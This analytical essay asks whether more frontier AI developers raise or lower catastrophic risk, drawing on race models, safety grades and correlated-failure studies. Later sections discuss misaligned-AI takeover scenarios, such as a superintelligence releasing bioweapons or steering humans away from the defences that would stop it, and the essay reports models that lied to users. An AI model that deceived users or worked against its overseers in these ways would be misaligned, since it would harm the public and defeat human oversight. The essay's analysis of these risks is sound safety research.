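The post also mentions a study that found firms impressively rational when bidding in federal auctions. AI companies probably wouldn't be as careful. A firm that bids too much loses its own money, but a company that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe gets the profits from deployment and shares the losses with everyone else. It may also expect a rival to deploy anyway, which would make its own restraint seem pointless.

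*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action is usually beneficial. It points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and that they give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such successes may be more memorable than the failures. History also contains only mistakes that humanity survived, so a record of useful leaks and inventions offers little guidance about an action involving AI that humanity might not survive.

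Laws can prevent the unilateralist's curse within one country by taking the decision away from individual companies. But Bostrom and colleagues note that this can recreate the problem among countries, because the country most favourable to an action is the most likely to allow it. For example, if ten countries forbid publishing a model's weights but an eleventh allows it, a developer there can publish them, and people in all eleven can download the model.

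### Could one success save the rest?

More developers also mean more chances to find a reliable way to align AI. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding one, the chance that at least one developer succeeds is 41 per cent with five developers and 99.5 per cent with fifty. If the developer that finds the method shares it, *p* could fall for everyone.

Hadshar replied to Scher that she was not convinced that going from one project to two or three would be harmful on balance. Davidson went further and argued that a single responsible laboratory might make the others safer. It could discover an alignment method that works for more powerful systems, or produce convincing evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power. It could also show that careful development is commercially viable, which would leave the others without an excuse for not doing the same. He would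 rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

Scher accepted part of this. He guessed that a shared alignment method would have a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe. He put the chance at 30 per cent for convincing evidence of danger and 20 per cent for better industry practices. His main doubt was whether other companies would respond as Davidson hoped.

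The risk also depends on whether a catastrophe or an alignment method comes first. Suppose each developer causes a catastrophe at a rate of 5 per cent a year and finds an alignment method at a rate of 10 per cent a year. If everyone adopts the method immediately, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is 5 ÷ (5 + 10), or one third. Adding developers doesn't change this chance, because it raises both rates in the same proportion.

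Now suppose the developer that finds the method uses it at once, but the others take a year to adopt it. The risk with a lone developer is still one third. With five developers, the total risk rises to 45 per cent, because four of them spend another year deploying unsafe systems. With fifty, it is 94 per cent. So under these assumptions, extra developers increase the total risk unless the rest of the field adopts a solution very quickly.

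The calculation is unfair to Davidson in one respect, because it treats all developers as equally able to solve the problem. He thinks success depends heavily on competence, focus and good management. If only two of the five leading laboratories can solve it, closing four at random leaves a 60 per cent chance that the remaining one cannot. Going from one developer to a few could then be worth the added risk, but going from a few to fifty is much harder to justify this way, since the few would probably already include a competent laboratory.

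Other developers would probably adopt a method that added little expense or delay and made their products work better. Adoption is less certain if the method delays each new model by, say, three months. A leading company that is only four months ahead would lose most of its lead by using it, unless its rivals did the same. The company that discovered the method would also have to give valuable trade secrets to its competitors. Scher thought the safety research that companies had published by late 2024 mostly had no direct application to their products, so it was weak evidence that they would share something this valuable.

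Davidson suggested that customers might reward a company that could prove its AI was aligned, since they would benefit from using it. Scher replied that fewer than 500 people might be able to check such a proof. Davidson answered that everyone else could rely on a regulator or a government institute, as they often do with technical safety claims. But a deceptive system might behave well in everyday use, so customers' own experience would give them little warning. In 2025, several companies released models that blatantly lied to users, and many people used them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on customers.

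A government could instead require every developer to use the method. Scher argued that rules strict enough to decide who may train which models, and how, would amount to centralisation. Davidson disagreed, because several companies would still have their own models and staff and could check one another's power. If he is right, a country can have both several developers and a common safety standard. But the standard would have to apply to developers abroad and people who retrain open models at home before any of them deployed a dangerous system.

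More groups may also be able to work on alignment without becoming frontier developers, because outside researchers can study existing models. Some alignment problems may appear only in the most capable systems, which outsiders often can't examine. For other problems, funding fifty groups to work on alignment would be much safer than funding them to become frontier developers.

By 2025 Davidson had become more worried about competition among developers. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were probably better than six.

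## Does a larger field make each developer less careful?

In the urn argument, each developer's risk is fixed, but that risk may depend on how many rivals the developer has. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 4.9 per cent. If five more join and everyone stays as careful, the total rises to 9.6 per cent. If the extra competition also doubles each developer's risk, the total rises to 18.3 per cent.

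Bostrom described how close competition could make developers less careful, partly because the leader can no longer pause for safety work without being overtaken. Some of this work may have to wait until a system is nearly finished, because the method of control has to fit that particular design. Bostrom imagined it taking six months after the AI is otherwise ready. A developer two years ahead could do the work and still be well in front, but one whose rivals are three months behind would lose the lead, possibly to someone less careful. With enough close rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards, and a larger group also finds it harder to agree to wait.

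Close competition could also rule out safety methods that make a system less useful. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept this for a while and look for a method that slows the AI less, but a developer in a close race would fall behind. Much smaller handicaps could matter too. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a safety method that reduced that length by 40 per cent would erase a four-month lead.

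Not all safety work slows a developer down. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that the argument needs only the weaker assumption that money spent on safety speeds up development less than money spent on other things. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, so competition may encourage it. Competition is more likely to discourage precautions that customers never notice, such as three extra months of testing.

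### A race in which developers choose their own risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. Each of *n* developers has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Because only the winner's AI matters, the number of developers can affect the risk only by changing how careful the winner is.

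A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the developer doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are random, with every value from 0 to *μ* equally likely. A large *μ* means skill matters more than taking risks. If *μ* is 5, the gap between the best and worst possible developers counts five times as much as abandoning all precautions.

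The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no developer can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one developer lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Beating an equally careful rival is worth *es* more than losing to it, so the expected gain is *εes*/*μ*.
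- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two developers each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five developers, each chooses one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Each developer is less likely to win when there are more of them, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

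The formula multiplies enmity by the number of developers, so doubling the field while halving enmity leaves the risk unchanged. Supporters of diffusion could reply that it might lower enmity. Developers may fear losing because a rival could use its AI to dominate them, and they would have less to fear if diffusion made domination impossible. Lower enmity might then make up for the larger field. But adding developers who deeply distrust one another, such as the national projects of hostile states, could increase enmity as well as the size of the field.

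Armstrong and colleagues also considered what happens when developers know more. If each of the *n* developers knows only its own capability, *c*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity. Less capable developers therefore take more risks, but the most capable one still wins. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level is Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, for example, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.4.

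The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What developers know | *μ* = 1, two developers | *μ* = 1, five developers | *μ* = 5, two developers | *μ* = 5, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Extra developers don't always raise the risk. When no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, and *μ* is 5, up to ten developers will all choose complete safety. When each knows only its own capability, going from two developers to five lowers the risk if *μ* is above about 3.8. This is because only weak developers skimp on safety in this case, and a weak developer is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

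When capabilities are public, adding developers always raises the risk, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The AI industry is nearer to this case than to the others because testers rank new models soon after release, although companies can hide the models they use internally. So the exception for private knowledge is a weak reason to add developers today.

### Splitting the field or adding to it

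Three papers from 2026 examine the race with more realistic assumptions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes a fixed pool of resources for the industry. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same pool is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

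The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI, while above it they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) describes a similar trap and argues that the race can stop only if developers themselves bear enough of the harm from a catastrophe.

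The critical size also determines whether extra resources make firms safer. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe because they spend some of the extra money on safety. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is almost the opposite of spreading a public computing budget across as many new developers as possible.

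A public project could still help in this model if it put safety before speed, because private competitors might respond by becoming more cautious. It would presumably need a real chance of winning to have that effect. Switzerland's Apertus was open and careful, but it was too far behind the frontier to give the leading developers much reason to change.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. This is closer to what happens when a government funds a new laboratory. The model's "takeoff period" begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers.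 A catastrophe at one developer destroys the value of all of them, and finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize.

A month's delay gives safety research more time, but it also postpones the developer's profits and may help a rival. The developer accepts the delay only if it reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle and measures it in cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe over the whole period. The hurdle for each of *N* racing developers is

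*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much a developer prefers earlier profits, *κ* is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The first term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of a danger that threatens everyone. The second grows because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from, even though *π* falls somewhat as developers join.

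Under Gan's main assumptions, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. If a rule held them all to the single pace that maximises their joint profits, the hurdle would be only 0.25 per cent.

| Developers | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
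| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages follow from Gan's assumptions and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent instead, a common rule for three developers lowers it to 3.8 per cent. Competition still matters, but there is much less risk for the rule to remove.

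The table also leaves out the danger that a new developer adds apart from its effect on competition. Gan divides a fixed amount of industry hazard among all developers, however many there are, which isolates the effect of competition on their behaviour. In another version, each developer brings its own hazard. The pressure from the prize is then greatest with three developers and eases as more join, so each may become slightly more careful and slow down a little. Total risk still rises with every developer added, from one to five.

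Making safety research more productive doesn't remove the pressure to race. In Gan's model, developers speed up when the technology becomes safer, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain in most of the cases where research is more productive. Requiring each developer to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common rule on pace lowers it to 4.1 per cent.

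### Does openness end the race or tighten it?

In Gan's model, one way for separate developers to slow down without a common rule is for them all to publish every discovery immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so racing no longer improves anyone's chance of winning the prize. They also share the same frontier, so whoever advances it bears the full increase in danger. As a result, they slow to the pace that the common rule would set.

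Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer and more dangerous. Gan's result is compatible with this because it applies only to complete and immediate openness. As Gan notes, a delay before publication restores some of the advantage of being first, and published discoveries also reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. Partial openness could therefore bring rivals closer together while still rewarding whoever is slightly ahead. Today's open-weight releases look more like partial openness, because the companies that publish weights still keep much of their research private.

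### When can rivals agree to slow down?

In the models so far, developers choose a level of risk or speed and stick to it. Real companies watch their competitors and respond, so each might hold back as long as the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time.

Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than a firm's maximum speed of 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's capability is ahead of safety research, and the risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and falls at a rate *β* with its rival's.

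Whether the firms race or show restraint depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. If this is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms can't sustain permanent restraint. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the firms show restraint, a leader may wait for its rival to catch up, and then both advance at the speed of safety research.

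In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint is then easier to sustain because the firms give up less progress by waiting. Higher risk also favours restraint, since each firm has more to fear from a race.

However, the firms care only about their own profits. If time is measured in years, an effective hazard just below the first cutoff of 0.5 means about a 39 per cent chance of disaster each year, and the firms still can't sustain permanent restraint. The example assumes extremely fast profit growth, but more generally, a risk may be too small to restrain the firms and still be far more than the public would accept.

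Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can see each other's progress only after a lag *L*, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival responds. For some levels of risk, restraint works only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten the lag. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but in their model, developers choose a safety level once and can't respond to what others do. Information about a close rival therefore encourages them to take risks, and they can't use it to punish a rival for racing.

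Fudenberg and Koh considered only two firms, so their paper doesn't show how a larger field would behave. Restraint would probably be harder to sustain among ten developers, since each would have nine others to watch and any of them could restart the race. A rival with little to lose from a disaster might not respond to the threat of one.

Gan's model gives another reason to expect restraint to spread less easily in a larger field. When one developer slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times a developer's value without it, where *N* is the number of developers, and speed up if it is less. Any prize is large enough with two developers, but it must be worth more than three times that value with three developers and more than fifteen times with five. Even when rivals do slow down, one developer's restraint has a limited effect. In the main three-developer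 case, if one almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. The same restraint by all three would lower the risk to 6 per cent.

### Could competition make developers safer?

Competition can also produce a race to the top, in which developers win customers by being safer. Buyers may prefer a model that won't leak their data or delete their files. Rivals have the skills and the commercial incentive to find and publicise such faults. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from testing each other's models for signs of misalignment. A single developer would have no equally capable competitor to test its models.

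*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this idea. It models a provider that supplies AI to several competing firms. Competition encourages those firms to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits, although it also reduces the profits that pay for the investment. The provider's own safety work benefits every firm it supplies, so the return on that work grows with the number of firms. This supports having many businesses build on a model, but not necessarily having many developers of frontier models.

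A race to the top on safety may need conditions like those in the drug industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that drug companies must test a product extensively before selling it. They also face liability for harm, and patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines with proven safety. AI developers face much weaker rules, and their customers can judge a model's capability much more easily than its safety.

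Audits could give buyers better information if companies published the results. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Gan's paper, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits, so buyers may learn little from them.

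The accord also leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Gan concludes the accord won't slow the race, because each developer gains as much as before from speeding up. His model doesn't measure how well the audits would work, so they might still catch dangerous systems.

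### How careful are developers now?

Developers differ widely in how much care they can show. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, graded eight companies in its AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

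Four of the five companies with the lowest grades were known for open-weight models. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes little would get a poor grade. Even so, the grades are a reason not to assume that new developers will be as careful as the current leaders. None of the main Chinese makers of open-weight models signed the White House accord.

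The companies with the best grades were also among the most capable, which suggests that a developer's position in the race might affect how careful it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this with pairs of people who repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Participants who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, much as weak developers take more risks in one version of the 2013 model. Participants also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. But playing a game is very different from running an AI company. The experiment also always had two players, so it can't show how people would behave with more competitors.

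The leading companies may have more money for safety research. Differences in law, company culture and willingness to publish could also explain the grades. A comparison of companies at one moment can't separate these causes from the effect of competition, and it can't show whether the leading companies would be more careful if the others disappeared.

Developers have made more safety promises as the field has grown, which doesn't fit a simple decline in care. Anthropic published the first major framework for managing severe risks from frontier AI in 2023, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. But models also became more dangerous and public pressure increased, so the promises don't show that competition made developers safer.

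Some of these promises explicitly depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI says it would first check that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic, which has one of the two best grades in the index, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. This is the loss of the option to pause that Bostrom described in 2016.

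A leading developer still has room for some delay, as Anthropic showed when it held Claude Mythos back from the public. But withholding a finished model reduces a developer's technical lead less than stopping work on the next one, because its staff can keep using the finished model for research.

OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is weaker evidence that competition reduces care. After Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Sam Altman put more resources into responding quickly. This shows that a rival's success can speed a company up, but the resources came from other planned products, so it doesn't show that OpenAI cut its safety work.

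There is stronger evidence that close rivals make it difficult to pause than that every additional developer makes the others less careful. A small laboratory two years behind gives the leaders little reason to hurry, but one that catches up could leave them too little time for testing. For now, most makers of open-weight models are some months behind, so the companies with better safety grades usually encounter new capabilities first. If diffusion closed that gap, developers with worse grades would more often be the first to encounter them.

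## Can many aligned systems contain a misaligned one?

The urn argument treats one misaligned system as enough for a catastrophe. Sam Altman's prediction of 2015, that many well-behaved AIs would restrain a bad one, contradicts this, and it is still the best defence of diffusion in a world where alignment sometimes fails. It has four premises:

1. Most of the capable systems are aligned.
2. The aligned systems are about as capable as the misaligned one.
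3. Systems fail independently, so whatever made one misaligned hasn't affected the rest.
4. Defence doesn't cost much more than attack.

If all four hold, adding developers can lower the risk. Suppose each developer has a 20 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system, and the aligned systems prevent a catastrophe whenever they outnumber the misaligned ones. With one developer, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. With five independent developers, at least three have to fail, so the risk drops to 5.8 per cent, compared with 67 per cent under the urn formula. With fifteen, it is 0.4 per cent.

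Shared flaws kept the total risk down in the urn argument, but here they remove the aligned systems that would defend against a misaligned one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw common to all developers, and that this accounts for about half of each developer's risk. The total risk with five developers is then 11 per cent, and it never falls below 10 per cent however many join.

The benefit also disappears if most systems are misaligned. When each developer has a 60 per cent chance of failing, going from one developer to five raises the risk from 60 to 68 per cent. Today's models usually do roughly what their developers intend, which gives the first premise some support but is weak evidence about much more capable systems. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

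### Copying a misaligned system's strategy

An aligned AI might keep up with a misaligned one by doing the same things. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) formulates this as the assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that gains them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later how to use it, as with money or computing power. For example, if a misaligned AI could get rich by designing chips, people with an equally capable aligned AI could have it design chips too.

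Under this assumption, people who start with aligned AI and nine-tenths of the world's resources should end up with about nine-tenths of the influence. The misaligned system would keep the other tenth, so this is closer to coexistence than containment.

Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for argument and discussed ways it could fail. People who think less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does may lose influence over that future, though he thought this might be only a one-time loss. He also worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

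Wei Dai, another researcher, objected that people may not understand a misaligned AI's best strategies well enough to copy them. Dai also argued that an AI that defers to its users even when they are mistaken would be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Christiano replied that developers could train the deployed AI on the judgments of an even smarter one, which would know as much as any unaligned AI about which resources are useful. This requires the smarter AI to be aligned already.

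### Does attack cost less than defence?

Copying an attacker's methods doesn't help if the attacker is willing to cause mass destruction. A country can't protect itself from an engineered plague by releasing another one, so containment also depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how hard it is to defend compared with attacking. Nobody has measured that balance for advanced AI, and it may differ between disease, hacking and persuasion.

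Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in detail for optimism about all three. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, in which a misaligned superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He calls his arguments speculative.

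In the scenario, the AI releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities. Buterin thinks defenders with comparable technology could prevent such a clean victory. He suggests that better air quality could cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. He thinks the likely reduction is 10- to 20-fold or more, which he says would stop even measles from spreading.

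The margin is smaller than he suggests. By the usual estimate, one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, and an outbreak dies out only when that number falls below one. A tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8. The calculation also assumes that almost everyone has the equipment. If clean air reached only the places where half of transmission happens, it would cut total transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, and the three measures together would cut it about sevenfold. Defenders have to equip most of the world's buildings to guard against an attacker who needs only one successful release.

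Buterin admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. But he aims to deter attacks rather than guarantee that every one fails. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it. This seems reasonable for an AI that can safely wait, but less so for one that expects people to shut it down soon.

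Buterin is more confident about hacking. If only an attacker has an excellent bug-finding AI, the attacker will find many bugs. If everyone has one, software companies can run it on their own code and fix the bugs before release. Buterin expects some bugs to remain, mainly in software that doesn't matter for security and in cases where people gave a poor description of what they wanted. His evidence is that carefully written code has had fewer bugs per thousand lines over time, according to an AI-generated survey. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than the mainstream view in cybersecurity.

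Diffusion has an advantage here because a software fix, unlike an air filter, costs almost nothing to copy. Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's models is a small precedent, since a less capable system from another developer was useful against a more capable one, although only after the attack.

Buterin wants people to defend themselves against persuasion with AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A superhuman persuader would then face a person helped by a slightly weaker AI analyst. His example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. Universal adoption would be difficult, but he thinks protecting politicians, civil servants and programmers at important companies might be enough.

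Some replies to Kokotajlo's LessWrong post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) criticise this part of the plan. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the scenario's bad ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal analysts would be no more trustworthy than the persuader. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. He suggested that if defence naturally stays ahead, such an AI should have existed before the problem did.

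### Building the defences first

Defence may eventually be affordable in all three areas but still arrive too late. Buterin's answer is "defensive acceleration" (d/acc), which means developing protective technology faster than the technology it protects against. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes four categories: large-scale physical defence, such as fortifications and satellite internet that keeps working in a crisis; protection against disease; cybersecurity; and defence against manipulation.

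They describe Buterin as rejecting a slowdown or pause in AI. But in *My response to AI 2027*, published in July 2025, he wrote that slowing down superintelligent AI is still good because it gives people more time to prepare. He favoured a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and supported transparency rules for AI companies and public AI projects. He thinks diffusion is important for maintaining a balance of power, since defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, though he doesn't think speeding up frontier AI is good merely because someone does it in the open.

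In April 2026 Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, in a16z's podcast episode *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to the summary in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon wants to push progress forward as fast as possible, while Buterin wants to accelerate more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. Buterin has the better case on containment. If everything speeds up equally, engineered pathogens arrive sooner along with the sensors that would detect them, and the sensors still have to be installed in buildings.

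Buterin's programme also needs institutions that the misaligned AI doesn't control. It wouldn't work if the AI could disable every country's defences at once by hacking, or if one system already ran the world's police and armies. He therefore wants local authorities to run physical security, ideally with open or locally developed technology. This is much closer to dividing control of police and armies than to publishing a model.

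A harder problem is that people would ask their best AI to design the defences, and it might be the misaligned one. Kokotajlo thinks a misaligned AI could fund many worthwhile defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it. Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that a company could ask the AI for its fifty best ideas, ask human experts for their own list, and treat any excellent idea the AI had missed as evidence of misalignment. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He gave the example of OpenAI, which can decline to reform its governance today without most people concluding that it has bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden thought the check could have a substantial effect if nearly everyone at the company took part. Kokotajlo accepted that this would be different from the situation he had been imagining, with leaders who trust their AI and a few worried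 junior employees.

A trustworthy system from a second developer would make Davidson's test much stronger, because it could suggest ideas that human experts would miss. But it would have to be free of the first system's flaws.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Even without a shared flaw, Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would protect people by itself. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that lived alongside them. He was also unsure whether openness would make AI systems more diverse overall, because it adds developers but encourages them to use the same code.

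Researchers have since measured how often different models fail together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to count how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used legal questions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote versions of the same missile-launch program, and the versions failed together more often than chance would predict. In the new study, AI agents using models from several companies wrote the programs in three programming languages.

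| Study | Material | Failures in common | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first leaderboard | 71 models, 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer in 60% of shared errors | 33% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues, second leaderboard | 349 models, 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer in 42% of shared errors | 13% by chance |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models, 568 forecasts | Average error correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |
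| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Legal questions | Failing models chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time | None given |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 programs, 1 million tests | Two or more programs failed on 429 tests | 115 if independent |

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when different companies built them on different architectures. This counts against containment, which would require the most capable models to check one another.

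Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared failures but doesn't eliminate them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated the similarity of 38 models by how well their writing compressed together, since two texts that share patterns take up less space as a pair. They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 means the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086.

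Distillation probably makes the problem worse. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attacks it takes to break most models in a group, and estimates that groups distilled from one frontier model take fewer than the groups they came from. So distillation, which helps open-weight developers stay close enough to the frontier to serve as a check, may also make their models less independent.

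A serious objection to these measurements is that models may fail the same questions because the questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both do badly on the hardest exam questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed leaderboard data of the kind Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess correlation vanished, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model shares a blind spot, the questions in it look hard and the method hides the correlation. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when the researchers analysed them alone, but correlated when they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models shared blind spots or the questions were just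 hard.

Correlated systems can still be useful together. Ron and colleagues had every possible trio of their 48 programs decide by majority vote. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million tests, while trios failed an average of 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 trios never failed. In the Colombian study, however, a vote among fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

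These results don't really conflict, because Ron and colleagues compared a trio with the average program, while the Colombian study compared a group with its best member. Someone who knew which AI was aligned could rely on it alone. People trying to contain a misaligned system usually wouldn't know this, so the comparison with the average, which favours having several systems, is closer to their position.

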